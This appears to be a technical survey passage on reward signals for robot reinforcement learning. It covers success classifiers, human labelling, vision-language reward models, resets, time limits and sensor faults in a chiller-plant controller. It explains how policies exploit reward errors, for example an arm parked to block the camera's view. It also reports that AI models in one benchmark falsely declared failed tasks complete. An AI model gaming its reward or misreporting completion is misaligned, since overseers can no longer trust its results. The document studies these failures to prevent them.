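If the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability of success, a rise in that probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds as much reward as a rise from 0.1 to 1. The policy therefore gets some guidance while it is still far from succeeding, provided the probability rises smoothly as the robot gets closer. The logarithm also rewards the policy for small steps toward anything the classifier mistakes for success.

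A classifier learns only enough to separate its training examples. Suppose all the success images for the drawer task show an open drawer with the arm reaching in front of the cabinet, and all the failure images show a closed drawer with the arm further back. A network could separate these by checking how much of the cabinet the arm hides, and it would score 100% on held-out images from the same recordings. During training, the policy would learn to park the arm in front of the cabinet, because that earns full reward even if the arm never touches the handle.

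Errors on ordinary test images don't reveal this problem, because those images come from human behaviour, whereas training moves the policy toward whatever scores highly. Singh and colleagues note that a fixed set of failure examples prevents the problem only if it covers the full range of states the robot could reach, and nobody can photograph all of those states in advance.

A method called VICE (variational inverse control with events) instead collects failure examples from the policy as it learns. The user supplies only images of success. After each round of training, the algorithm adds every state the policy visited to the failure examples and updates the classifier. If the robot starts hiding the cabinet with its arm, the next update includes many images of the hidden cabinet, all labelled as failures, and the reward for hiding it disappears.

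This also labels the policy's real successes as failures, which looks like a mistake. It works because the user's success images stay in the training set. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of both kinds and can represent any function, its best output for a state s is

D(s) = p_E(s) / (p_E(s) + p_π(s))

Here p_E(s) is how often state s appears among the user's examples, and p_π(s) is how often it appears among the states the policy visited. The arm-in-front trick never appears among the examples, so D is 0. A real success that is equally common in both sets still gets 0.5. Luo and colleagues compare the arrangement in SERL to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

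However, the output is no longer the probability that the task succeeded. If the policy reaches a success state three times as often as it appears in the examples, D falls to 0.25. A fixed cutoff of 0.85, such as the one *PAKT* uses for its own classifier, would then reject that state even though the task succeeded. The formula also penalises successes that the user didn't think to include. If all the examples show the drawer open in daylight, the classifier treats an equally open drawer at dusk as a false success.

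The original version of VICE also needed a lot of data. Singh and colleagues report that with image observations it usually took about 50,000 success images and millions of interaction steps. They adapted it to reuse old data and added questions for a person to answer.

### Asking a person about selected states

The policy trains for a fixed number of steps on the classifier's reward. The algorithm then selects the unlabelled state with the highest success probability since the last query and shows its image to the user, who answers yes or no. It adds the image and answer to the training set, updates the classifier, and resumes training the policy until the next query.

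In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples people should label, usually those the model is least sure of. Singh and colleagues found that it worked better to ask about the states the model rated most likely to be successes. If the model gives a failure a 0.98 probability of success, the policy learns to reach that state for its high reward, and a correct label removes the reward. Labeling a state rated at 0.5 matters less because it earns little reward anyway. Successes are also rare early on, and asking about the most promising states is more likely to turn up a new one.

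In "End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering", a person judged whether a real robot had succeeded in 25 to 75 states per training run, out of tens of thousands recorded. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method that learned from people's comparisons of pairs of clips and needed about a thousand answers even in simulation. Learning to drape a cloth, shelve a book or push a mug onto a coaster took the robot between one and four hours.

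Each question covers one image, so if a policy has found two different ways to fool the classifier, catching both takes at least two questions. With 50 questions spread over 40,000 steps, a new trick can earn reward for up to 800 steps before anyone sees it. The user also has to be able to judge the image. If the arm hides the drawer, the user can only guess whether it is open, and a wrong yes teaches the classifier the mistake that the question was meant to catch.

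### A person with a button

The simplest detector is a person who watches each attempt and presses a button when it succeeds. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) used such a person as the standard for judging automatic rewards. The robot arm initially opened a drawer in 10% of trials and moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5%. Training on human judgments raised these success rates to 90% and 75%.

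Each run lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts per run. That is manageable for one task but unrealistic for hundreds. An automatic detector saves less work when someone already stands next to the robot to put the objects back, as in many experiments, because one more press per attempt adds almost no work.

Unlike a camera-based detector, a person can walk over and look behind the arm or tug the connector. But two people may disagree about whether a nearly open drawer counts as open, and one person's standard may slip over an afternoon. A person who presses the button late can also reward the wrong action, as a late sensor reading can, but asking for the verdict after the attempt has ended avoids that.

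### General reward models

Rules, classifiers and buttons need new work for each task, while a general reward model needs only a new written instruction. Most general reward models build on vision-language models trained on large collections of images, video and text. Three reward models from 2026 produce the score in different ways.

*RoboReward* grades a finished attempt from 1 to 5, where 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and 5 means complete. Public robot recordings consist mostly of successes, so the researchers had to create failures. They changed the instructions paired with successful videos, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the new instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. The resulting 45,000 training examples included real failures from another project, but without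 the created ones, the smaller of the two models was wrong by an average of 1.45 grades on the researchers' benchmark. Including them reduced the average error to 0.85.

*Robometer* scores an attempt while it is still running. For each of eight frames, it estimates progress between 0 and 1 and, separately, the probability of success. The researchers trained the progress estimate on successful recordings, using the fraction of the recording that had elapsed as the target, so the halfway frame gets 0.5 regardless of how much of the task the robot has completed. Failed recordings have no such target, so to use them the model also learns to judge which of two videos better fulfils an instruction. The pairs include a success and a failure at the same task, videos of different tasks, and videos played partly backwards, which look like a robot undoing its work. The full data set has more than a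 million recordings from 21 kinds of robot.

*TOPReward* uses an existing vision-language model with no reward training. The model receives a video and a prompt containing the statement that the video shows a robot completing the instruction, followed by a question about whether this is true. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer "True". Scoring longer and longer portions of a video gives a progress curve. The researchers chose this approach because vision-language models are often poor at writing percentages, even when their internal probabilities separate success from failure well.

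The cutoff for this score needs calibration. On 150 successful recordings, the score averaged −1.68 (a probability of about 19%) with the correct instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6%) with an instruction from another task. The averages are far apart, but a rule that accepted only probabilities above 50% would reject a typical success.

### What the test results show

Two of the teams compared their model with the other's, and each found its own to be better:

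| Test | Robometer | RoboReward (4B) | TOPReward (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of frames within a success, in *Robometer* | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Ranking of failed, partial and full successes, in *Robometer* | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Order of frames within a success, in *TOPReward* | 0.86 | | 0.94 |
| Separating successes from failures, in *TOPReward* | 0.93 | | 0.94 |

The frame-order tests measure whether the score rises over the course of a successful video. A score that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect 1, so these tests are weak evidence of whether a model can detect success. The other two rows are more relevant. The ranking score is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.64 means about 82% of pairs were right if there were no ties. The last row gives the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen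 failure. The two models are practically equal on that measure, although TOPReward reached 0.965 with a larger vision-language model.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the prompt was formatted. *TOPReward* reports that putting the question in the usual chat format can lower its scores substantially, so another team could easily get worse results from the same method. The two papers also used different recordings and robots. Neither ranking is enough to choose a model for a new task.

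Even a single model's errors vary a lot between tasks. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models available around the end of 2025, and their own larger model came first with an average error of 0.67 grades. On recordings from one two-armed robot, its error was 1.39 grades, which is enough to confuse a finished task with one that has clearly failed.

### Counting false successes during training

Tests on recordings cannot show what happens once a policy starts to pursue the score. *Robometer* includes a trial that does. A robot arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table, and the starting policy managed this 20% of the time. The reward model also decided when an attempt had succeeded and should end. Robometer used its usual cutoff of 0.6, and RoboReward had to give a grade of 5. Training ran for 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes:

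| Reward model | True positives | False positives | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% |

Of the 51 attempts that RoboReward accepted, 45 were failures. It often gave the top grade when the arm was handling an object other than the bowl, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the wrong behaviour. In a second trial, the arm had to put corn in a pot and then add the lid. RoboReward often gave a 5 when the corn had landed near the pot rather than in it, so the robot moved on to the lid. The success rate stayed at 20%, compared with 70% when Robometer supplied the reward.

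The comparison puts RoboReward at some disadvantage, because its makers designed it to grade finished attempts. Here it had to grade attempts in progress, which gave it many chances to give a 5 by mistake. In Lee and colleagues' own experiments, the larger model graded each attempt once, at the end. The arm then opened the drawer in 80% of trials, compared with 90% when humans gave the verdicts, a difference of two trials out of 20. The gap was larger on the monkey task, at 50% against 75%. The drawer instruction was only to pull the drawer out, so the model did not have to tell one drawer from another.

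None of the 18 attempts Robometer accepted was a false positive, but a sample this small is statistically compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 15% among accepted attempts. The result also doesn't carry over to every task. In the CriticHack experiments, with the same cutoff, Robometer accepted most of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer. A bowl among other objects on a table is easier to recognise than one of two nearly identical drawers.

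Adding failure examples from the task at hand can help. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) trained a robot arm on three tasks, using either the released version of Robometer or versions adapted with a few failures from the same tasks. The average success rate after training was 40% with the released version and between 60% and 73% with the adapted ones. The failures that worked best also took the most effort to collect: a person guided the arm through a mistake, and the robot replayed it. Simulated failures and videos of a person failing with bare hands worked nearly as well and took much less effort.

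Adapting with ten recorded policy attempts per task improved scores on a separate test set, but adapting with twenty made them worse than no adaptation. The researchers also trained for longer with more data, so they could not tell whether the extra examples or the extra training caused the decline.

### A final verdict or a running score

A success-or-failure reward at the end of each attempt is easy to define and check, but it is uninformative at the start of training, when nearly every attempt fails and all failures get the same reward. A running score can reward a robot arm for reaching a drawer's handle before it has ever opened the drawer, but the score has to be roughly right in many more situations.

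Lee and colleagues compared yes-or-no rewards with progress grades in simulation, where the true outcome was available. A correct yes or no was enough for good learning. When a trained model supplied the reward, a yes or no worked clearly worse than a progress grade, and it made little difference whether the grade had five levels or was continuous. This is probably partly because a model that gives a 4 instead of a 5 still provides most of the reward, while a yes-or-no model can turn a slight misjudgment into a reward of zero. Both kinds of reward came once per attempt, so the experiment supports partial credit but doesn't show that scoring every step is better.

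Scoring progress at every step can make training worse, even when the final verdict on success is correct. In one of Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' tasks, the arm had to stack cups, some of which were already stacked at the start. The original Robometer gave a progress score of about 0.5 before any cup had moved. Training with this score reduced the success rate from 45% to 5%, although a person supplied the verdict on success in these runs.

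A per-step score can also discourage the robot from finishing. Suppose the arm reaches a progress of 0.9 at step 100 of an attempt that may last 240 steps. If the reward is the progress score, waiting there earns 0.9 × 140 = 126, while finishing at once earns 1 and ends the attempt. *Robometer* avoided this in the bowl task by subtracting 1 at every step except the successful one. Waiting then earns −0.1 per step, or −14 in total, so finishing is better. The subtraction also increases the incentive to trigger a false success, because a false success ends the penalties just as a real one does.

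Another remedy is to reward the change in progress since the previous step. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one, so the robot gets no reward for waiting or for starting in a scene that already scores 0.5. The imitation weights in *TOPReward* are a version of this, in which a step that raises the score can count for up to twice as much. The resulting policies did better than plain imitation on all six tasks, including the toy-car task. But rewarding changes does not correct a score that rises for the wrong reason. On a failed pouring attempt that a person rated 0.4, the original Robometer's score climbed to 0.77 just because the cup was moving, and most of that rise would still have been rewarded.

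Running scores can also be used to spot failures early. *Robometer* describes a monitor that flags an attempt when the progress score falls steadily over a short window, for instance after the arm drops an object. In a test on 100 recordings of seven tasks, it caught an average of 77% of failures and wrongly flagged 30% of successes. An operator can use it to choose which attempts to review, but as the only source of reward it would count almost a quarter of failures as successes.

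## Resetting the task and marking where an attempt ends

A *reset* returns the robot and its surroundings to a starting condition between attempts. If the task is to open a drawer, a success detector can measure whether the drawer is open at the end, but crediting the robot with opening it also requires checking that the drawer was closed at the start. Checking that the reset worked is a second measurement, which can also be wrong.

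### What an unnoticed failed reset does to the score

Suppose a routine is meant to close the drawer before every attempt, but 5% of the time it leaves the drawer open and nobody notices. A policy that does nothing scores 5%. A policy that opens a closed drawer 20% of the time, and leaves an open one alone, scores 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 24%. In general, a true success rate of p is measured as 0.05 + 0.95p, so the worst policies gain the most. Early in training, when the true rate may be 1%, about 84% of the rewards come from attempts that began with the drawer open.

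The recorded starting conditions are wrong as well. The log lists 100 attempts from a closed drawer when only 95 started that way, so any estimate of how success depends on the starting position is unreliable. Partial reset failures are harder to spot. If the drawer starts 30 mm open and ends 54 mm open, it meets the threshold from the CriticHack experiments, although the robot moved it only 24 mm.

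A simple way to catch some failed resets is to run the success detector before the robot moves and discard the attempt if it already detects success. This catches a drawer left fully open, but detecting one left 30 mm open requires measuring its starting position.

The starting condition includes the robot's own position. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, ran a small arm that moved a cube from a table to a tray and back. The policy for placing the cube worked when they tested it alone, then failed five times out of five in the continuous loop. Each attempt in the loop began wherever the arm had last stopped, but every demonstration had begun from the same home position. Sending the arm home between attempts, which took about five seconds, fixed the problem.

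### Ways to put the scene back

| Method | What it needs | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Somebody beside the robot throughout | The attempt starts while a hand is still in the scene |
| Spring, barrier or other fixture | Hardware built for the task | It jams, or it changes the task |
| Scripted motion | Objects that end up in predictable places | The gripper misses an object that has rolled away |
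| Learned reset policy | 50 to 100 demonstrations of resetting | It fails from end states that the demonstrations left out |
| Tasks that undo each other | A reversible task and a reward for each direction | An object lands where neither task can start |

Even a reset by hand needs a check. Telrandhe and Sharma found two attempts, each under two seconds long, that had begun while a person was still moving the cube. The software had scored both as successes for the robot. After seeing the problem, Telrandhe and Sharma set a rule that no valid attempt can be that short, and used it to exclude both.

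A spring can reset the drawer without software, but it pulls the drawer shut as soon as the gripper lets go, so the detector has to check the drawer before then. Barriers interfere less with detection. *ScaleEvals* (2026), a system for testing policies without resets, uses acrylic walls to keep objects within the robot's reach.

Scripted resets can also start practice partway through a task. In *ENPIRE* (2026), an AI agent calls scripted skills that put the robot at the start of the hardest phase, such as the moment before it inserts a pin. This concentrates practice on the difficult part, but the success rate then applies only to that part. If a robot inserts the pin 80% of the time from there, and reaches that position unaided 70% of the time, it completes the whole task in 56% of attempts.

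### AutoEval: a learned reset with its own check

A detailed account of learned resets comes from a system that evaluates policies and does not train them. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, built three stations where a robot arm could test other groups' policies around the clock. The tasks were opening and closing a drawer, moving a toy aubergine between a sink and a basket, and folding a cloth. They prepared each station as follows:

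1. They operated the arm by hand and saved about 1,000 images, which took less than ten minutes. They labelled the images and trained a vision-language model on them to answer a question such as whether the drawer is open.
2. They recorded 50 to 100 demonstrations of putting the scene back, starting from the end states of both successful and failed attempts. A reset policy learned to imitate these. For one drawer task, a scripted motion was reliable enough.
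3. They trained a second classifier to recognise whether the reset had worked. If it had not, the reset policy ran again, and after about three failures the system sent a message to a person.
4. They limited the arm's reach and motor effort, and added software that restarts a failed motor.

Each attempt runs for a fixed number of steps, at most 70 for the drawer. The first classifier judges the final image, and the reset policy then restores the scene. Building a station takes one to three hours of human work. The paper gives a capacity of 500 attempts a day, although a 24-hour run on the drawer completed about 850, with three human interventions. Each intervention takes about a minute, but the robot stands idle until somebody responds. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a day with three interventions yields about 19 hours of testing.

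To check the scores, human evaluators tested six policies on the five tasks, with 50 attempts per policy and task. The correlation between the two sets of results averaged 0.942, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A second measure averages each policy's worst ranking error over all policies. The size of an error is the difference in success rate between the two policies ranked in the wrong order. The average was 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

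Neither measure would reveal the failed resets in the drawer example, because turning every success rate p into 0.05 + 0.95p leaves the ranking unchanged and the correlation at exactly 1. The raw counts are more informative. Of the 30 pairs, 18 are identical, AutoEval's count is higher in ten, and the human count is higher in two. In total, AutoEval reported 408 successes in 1,500 attempts, and the human evaluations reported 379. For one policy, AutoEval counted 5 successes in 50 attempts at closing the drawer, and people counted none. The largest gap was on the cloth task, where AutoEval counted 12 successes and people counted 3. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but unnoticed failed resets would also raise AutoEval's counts above the human ones.

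Zhou and colleagues deployed a success classifier or reset policy only once it worked correctly more than 95% of the time. After two months and about 200 hours of operation, both still scored 96%. They examined 50 attempts at putting the aubergine in the sink and found three that AutoEval had wrongly scored as successes because the reset had failed. The second classifier was supposed to prevent this, but when nearly all resets work, it can be accurate overall and still miss most of the failed resets.

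A person can correct most of these errors afterwards. In one to two minutes, they can look through the report on 50 attempts, remove those with failed resets and relabel the rest. Cameras don't show motor temperature, so it needs a different remedy. One policy's scores fell after about eight hours of continuous testing, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to overheating motors. The stations now pause for 20 minutes every six hours.

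AutoEval only tests policies, so a scoring error cannot change how they behave, but a policy trained on the same scores could learn from the false successes.

AutoEval's resets suit short tasks. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) describes a system for longer tasks, where a policy may fail at any stage. The system estimates the state in which an attempt ended and plans the reset from there, so an error in the estimate can lead to a wrong reset.

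### Learning without resets

A robot can avoid most resets by practising a task and its opposite in turn. For example, a forward policy opens a drawer and a backward policy closes it, so each leaves the drawer in the position where the other should start. The two policies need separate rewards because a closed drawer is a failure for the forward policy and a success for the backward one.

MEDAL++, a 2023 system that Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues described in *Self-Improving Robots*, learned the rewards for its forward and backward policies from demonstrations. Each reward came from a classifier, and the states the policy visited were continually added to the classifier's training data as failures. The forward classifier's examples of success were the last few frames of each demonstration, and the backward classifier's were all the earlier frames, so the backward policy was rewarded for returning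 to any point along the demonstrated path. Control switched between the policies after a fixed number of steps, and people could occasionally reset the scene. On four real tasks, including hanging a cloth on a hook and inserting a peg, practice improved the success rate by 30% to 70% over a policy that only imitated the demonstrations.

With two rewards, an error in one can let the other policy succeed without doing anything. Suppose the forward policy fails to open the drawer but its detector registers a success. The backward policy then starts with the drawer already closed, does nothing, and receives its reward because the drawer is closed. The log shows a complete cycle, although the drawer never moved. Comparing images from before and after each attempt would reveal that the backward policy changed nothing, provided the comparison checks whether the drawer moved.

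Training without resets also makes the training reward harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues found that a simulated hand trained without resets brought its object close to the target during training but did badly when tested from other starting positions. They attribute this to the hand spending nearly all its time at the goal. A robot that opens the drawer once and stays there would also earn a high training reward. A fair test still has to start with the drawer closed, so someone or something has to close it first.

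The system in *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses each task to suit the scene left by the last attempt. Its robot arm had eight tasks in four reversible pairs, including opening and closing a drawer. A vision-language model identifies which tasks are possible in the current scene and favours those with low recent success. It then compares images from before and after the attempt to supply the reward. Human-judged success rose from 55% to 71.9%. One six-hour run covered 456 attempts and needed 30 manual recoveries, 21 of them because an object had fallen into an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

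In a separate test, the model chose a possible task in 96 of 100 scenes. The other 4% could lead to repeated errors, because an impossible task ends in a recorded failure, which lowers that task's recent success rate and makes the system more likely to choose it again.

Simulated experiments show how quickly learning can suffer as resets become rarer. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CRONOS*, trained two large pretrained policies to put objects on plates and similar receptacles. With a reset before every task, both reached 65% success. With a reset every four tasks, they reached 37% and 25%, and with one every 32 tasks, 0% and 2%. Objects gradually spread out and left the robot's reach, after which no attempt could succeed. The researchers then tried several remedies on the second policy:

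- Returning only the arm to its usual position between tasks, which needs no human help, added 25 points at the shorter interval and 10 at the longer one.
- Resetting the scene whenever an object had fallen off the table or out of reach raised success from 14% to 64% at the longer interval.
- Training the policy to move objects back itself did no better than the occasional scheduled resets.

The second remedy still performed best when all methods were allowed the same number of resets. It depends on knowing where the objects are, which the simulator reports exactly. A real robot would have to detect a lost object with its own sensors. Policies trained in untidy scenes also coped better with object positions they had not encountered before.

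Recent systems need less human help, but none of their results supports leaving a robot unattended indefinitely. *UniIntervene* (2026), which trains a recovery policy for learning on real robots, still needs people for rare or unsafe failures.

### When the detector also ends the attempt

Many training programs stop an attempt as soon as the detector reports success. This saves robot time, but it also prevents the camera from recording later images that could show the detector was wrong. Suppose the gripper blocks the camera's view at step 100 and the detector wrongly reports that the drawer is open. Ten steps later, the arm would have moved aside and revealed the closed drawer. If the attempt ends at step 100, a person reviewing the recording sees only the misleading image. After a false negative, the attempt continues, so the detector can still recognize the success in later images.

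The success test in *Robometer* ends attempts in this way. In the CriticHack drawer data, Luo and colleagues found that the test's mean detection step was 236 out of 300 for attempts that opened the wrong drawer and 295 for real successes. Stopping at detection would therefore tend to cut the wrong-drawer attempts shorter. They could measure this because they ended attempts at detection only when calculating the reward, and let the simulated robot continue to step 300.

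Similarly, after detecting a success, a real robot can release the handle, move its arm out of the way and take another image before the system assigns the reward. Telrandhe and Sharma's detector waits for the cube to stay almost still for 15 frames, because a cube passing over the tray can look as if it is inside. Letting a random sample of attempts continue to full length after a detected success would also give an estimate of how many detections were false.

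Where an attempt ends also affects whether it counts as a success. AutoEval judges the last image. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots on rewards from a video-language model, counts an attempt as successful in its evaluations if the robot completes the task at any step, even if the result doesn't last. A drawer that opens fully and then rolls shut before the attempt ends would therefore fail in AutoEval but pass in SOLE-R1.

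### A test with a deliberately unreliable detector

In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) simulated a system in which a planning model divides a task into short commands and a second model moves a two-armed robot. A success detector decides when a command is complete and the planner should issue another. They tested the detector's false positives and false negatives separately. With the detector as accurate as they could make it, the robot completed 57% of long tasks, compared with 52% when a timer returned control to the planner every eight seconds.

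They then made the detector give wrong answers at random, with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%. In one series it reported success for unfinished commands (false positives), and in the other it missed real successes (false negatives). An error rate of 10% did not reduce performance. At higher rates, false negatives reduced it moderately and false positives reduced it drastically, probably because the planner moved on to the next command too soon. For example, a robot told to open a drawer and put a pen inside would try to put the pen in while the drawer was still closed.

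The random errors were independent from one check to the next, so the results may understate the harm false negatives do in practice. If each check independently has a 50% chance of missing a success, five in a row will all miss it only 3% of the time, and the command soon ends. A camera with a blocked view would miss all five. Hu and colleagues point out that real detectors may make such persistent errors, which would keep the robot for a long time on a command it has already completed.

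The experiment also tested execution, not training, so no policy learned from the false reports. The planner could look at the scene again and repeat a command, which limits the damage from a false positive. If a false positive ends a training attempt, the robot can't retry within that attempt.

### Time limits are not failures

An attempt that reaches its time limit has stopped because the software stopped it. The robot may have been about to succeed, and a learning algorithm needs to know this. Many algorithms estimate V(s), the total reward they expect from state s onward. After each step, they adjust that estimate toward

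y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

Here r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and d is 1 if the task has really ended and 0 if it could have continued. Setting d to 1 is right when the drawer is fully open, because no further reward is available.

Suppose the time limit arrives when the arm is holding the handle, ten steps from success. If success earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, that position is worth about 0.90. If the log marks the time limit as a failure, d is 1 and the target becomes 0. If this happens on one visit in five, the estimate falls to about 0.72, and the algorithm undervalues holding the handle. Raffin avoids the same mistake at the edge of the tracked area by having the algorithm estimate the reward the robot would have gone on to earn.

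With a penalty of 1 at every step, the error goes the other way and makes being stuck look less bad than it is. When γ is 0.99, a robot that would never finish faces a total discounted penalty of up to 100, but if the time limit is marked as an end, the total from its last step is counted as only 1.

The software has to save the final observation before the reset. Otherwise the next state s′ shows the scene after the reset, and the algorithm learns that holding the handle leads straight back to the starting position. When a task has a real deadline, such as a part leaving on a conveyor belt, running out of time is a failure, and the policy should receive the remaining time as an input.

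Recording the reason for every ending keeps these cases apart:

| Why the attempt ended | Task result | Later reward in the learning target |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reported success | Success, if a later check agrees | None |
| Robot fell or lost the object for good | Failure | None |
| Time limit | Unfinished | Estimated from the last observation before the reset |
| Motor or sensor fault | Unknown until someone finds the cause | Leave out the affected steps |
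| Bad starting condition | No valid result | Discard the attempt |

A policy can cause the hardware faults that interrupt its attempts. AutoEval repeats any attempt in which a motor fails and leaves the interrupted attempt out of the score. Many of these failures happen because the arm hits the scene hard, so a rough policy gets more repeat attempts than a gentle one. Reporting the number of faults beside the success rate would show how often this happens.

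Limits can also cause completed tasks to be scored as failures. *CaPtain* (2026) trained a model that controls a robot by sending a limited number of requests and then declaring the task finished. Late in training, the model still solved about 65% of tasks, but the share it both solved and finished properly fell from about 60% to 44%. In the attempts behind this drop, the model used up its requests rechecking scenes it had already solved.

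In *ICLWorld* (2026), which tests AI models on robot tasks, the step limit ended almost no failed runs. GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed runs and wrongly declared the task done in 24%. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly declared the task done in 56% of its failed runs. Recording only "failure" would hide this difference, which matters if the model's declaration ends the attempt and triggers the reset.

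## Computing reward from plant instruments

A chiller plant cools a building day and night. Its operation has no separate attempts that begin, end and count as a success or failure, as a robot's attempts at a drawer do. Nobody can return the building to yesterday's temperature and repeat the morning.

Some actions also take a long time to show their effect. A new water-flow setting takes effect within about five minutes, but a chiller that is switched off must stay off for two hours, because the plant's rules forbid frequent starts and stops. The order in which the chillers are rotated matters over several weeks. In the chiller study, Luo and colleagues gave the learned policy the fast decisions, chose the number of running chillers with a hand-written rule, and did not change the rotation order.

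Data are scarce, at about 300 samples a day. The engineers also had to use instruments installed to run the plant rather than to score a policy. They used 50 of the 176 available measurements.

Finally, the reward depends heavily on conditions the policy doesn't control. A hot afternoon or a full shopping centre raises energy use however good the policy's settings are.

### How the chiller policy used its readings

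A chiller moves heat between two loops of water. One loop carries heat out of the building, and the other carries it to cooling towers outdoors, where some of the water evaporates. Compressors, pumps and tower fans all use electricity. If they use a total of 40 kWh in five minutes, the observed reward r̂ is −40.

The 24 limits on sensor readings are not part of that number. The engineers found it very hard to get plant managers to put a price on breaking a limit, so they kept the limits separate and had a neural network predict 25 quantities for each possible action. One is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 are the highest or lowest values that the limited readings will reach in that time. Every five minutes, the software goes through these steps:

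1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obey 59 fixed rules, such as the allowed range of each water temperature.
2. Ten networks, trained from different random starting points, predict the 25 quantities for each combination. The spread between their answers serves as a measure of uncertainty.
3. It discards any combination that is predicted to break a limit, after adding a safety margin equal to the spread.
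4. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it tries a promising combination that the networks are unsure about.

A faulty energy meter therefore affects how the policy ranks the permitted settings, while a faulty thermometer with a limit attached affects which settings are permitted. The safety margin offers little protection against bias. If the thermometer reads 2°F low, all ten networks are trained on the same low readings, so their temperature predictions can agree closely and still be wrong.

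Accurate readings weren't enough either. The old rule-based controller had rarely varied its settings, so networks trained on its records could predict energy use well from just the weather and the building's demand. These networks were useless for choosing an action because their predictions didn't depend on the settings.

The engineers found this by changing one setting in a recorded situation and checking whether the prediction moved as expected. For example, at a load of 200 tons (a ton is about 3.5 kW of cooling), running two chillers takes more energy than running one, but at 800 tons it takes less. They improved the networks by giving them fewer inputs and training them only on data collected while the learned policy was in control, even though they had about ten times as much older data.

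### Comparing energy use in different weather

A simple comparison of energy bills could overstate the policy's savings if the policy ran in milder weather than the rule-based controller. Suppose the rule-based controller uses 300 kWh in a cool hour and 600 kWh in a hot one, while the policy uses 270 and 570. The real savings are 10% and 5%. If 60% of the policy's hours are cool but only 40% of the rule-based controller's are, their averages are 390 and 480 kWh, so the policy appears to save 19%.

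Luo and colleagues reduced this problem by switching controllers every day and comparing only hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load. They excluded the two hours after each switch, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They then averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group of conditions, and calculated savings of 9% and 13%.

Switching daily also protects the comparison from some meter errors. If the energy meter reads 5% high throughout, both controllers' figures rise by 5% and the percentage saving stays the same. Slow drift largely cancels too, because both controllers are measured with the same meter over the same weeks.

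Heat stored in the building is harder to exclude. If the policy lets walls and furniture warm slightly, the rule-based controller has to remove that heat the next day, which lowers the policy's measured energy use and raises the controller's. Two hours may not be long enough to eliminate this effect, although the limits on water temperature should keep it small.

The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, when the plant had spare capacity and more options for which machines to run. They also grew during at least one trial. The researchers suggest that more training data, software fixes during the trial, and autumn weather may have contributed. Both trials lasted only three months. The engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers beforehand, so savings over an untuned plant might be larger.

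### Faults, drift and recalibration

The sensor faults that the engineers found have different effects depending on where they occur:

| Fault | In the energy meter | In a temperature with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck on one value | Every action earns the same reward | The limit never applies, or always does |
| Sudden jump | Actions near the jump get undeserved credit or blame | The permitted settings change overnight |
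| Impossible value | One sample can distort the energy prediction | Every setting may look forbidden |
| Wrong units | The reward changes scale | Water at 12°C passes a limit of 45°F, because 12 is less than 45 |

The engineers corrected some faulty values by recalculating them or inferring them from other readings, and dropped the rest from the training data. At the second plant, a checklist from the first made the search for faults much quicker. Automatic checks caught many faults during operation, but others were found only when someone watched the policy closely or after control had gone back to the old rules.

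Drift is harder to see in a single sensor's readings, so Luo and colleagues compared pairs of sensors. All the chillers feed one common pipe. When only one chiller is running, the thermometers at its outlet and in the common pipe measure nearly the same water, so a plot of one reading against the other should follow a diagonal line. Some points lay off the line, and in one plot the points shifted abruptly when somebody recalibrated the chillers' thermometers.

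Recalibrating a sensor improves its readings but can temporarily make the policy worse. The engineers retrained the networks every day on all the data collected so far. If the networks had a month of data when the sensor was recalibrated, its corrected readings would make up about 3% of the total after one day and 19% after a week. The rest would still contain the old offset. If the plant records calibration dates, engineers can correct or remove the older readings.

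### When two thermometers disagree

The same kind of offset lies behind the policy's choice to set a chiller to 47°F when the limit on the supply water was 45°F. Luo and colleagues took the supply thermometer to be right, but the two readings are compatible with several true temperatures:

| Which thermometer is right | True temperature at a setting of 45°F | True temperature at a setting of 47°F |
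|---|---|---|
| Supply pipe | 43°F | 45°F |
| Chiller | 45°F | 47°F |
| Neither, each is 1°F out | 44°F | 46°F |

In every row, the chiller's thermometer matches its setting and the supply thermometer reads 2°F lower. More data from these two sensors can't show which row is true.

The energy meter can't distinguish the three cases either, because a chiller does less work when it makes warmer water, so the higher setting saves energy in all of them. If the supply thermometer is right, the 45°F setting had been cooling the water more than necessary, and the policy removed that waste. If it reads 2°F low, part of the saving comes from supplying water warmer than the managers allowed.

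The recalibration in the plot suggests that somebody had judged the chillers' thermometers to be wrong, which supports the researchers' interpretation. This evidence is weak, though, because the plot doesn't show what that person calibrated them against. If it was the supply thermometer, the recalibration would have copied any error in it. A third, recently calibrated thermometer in the same water would settle the question.

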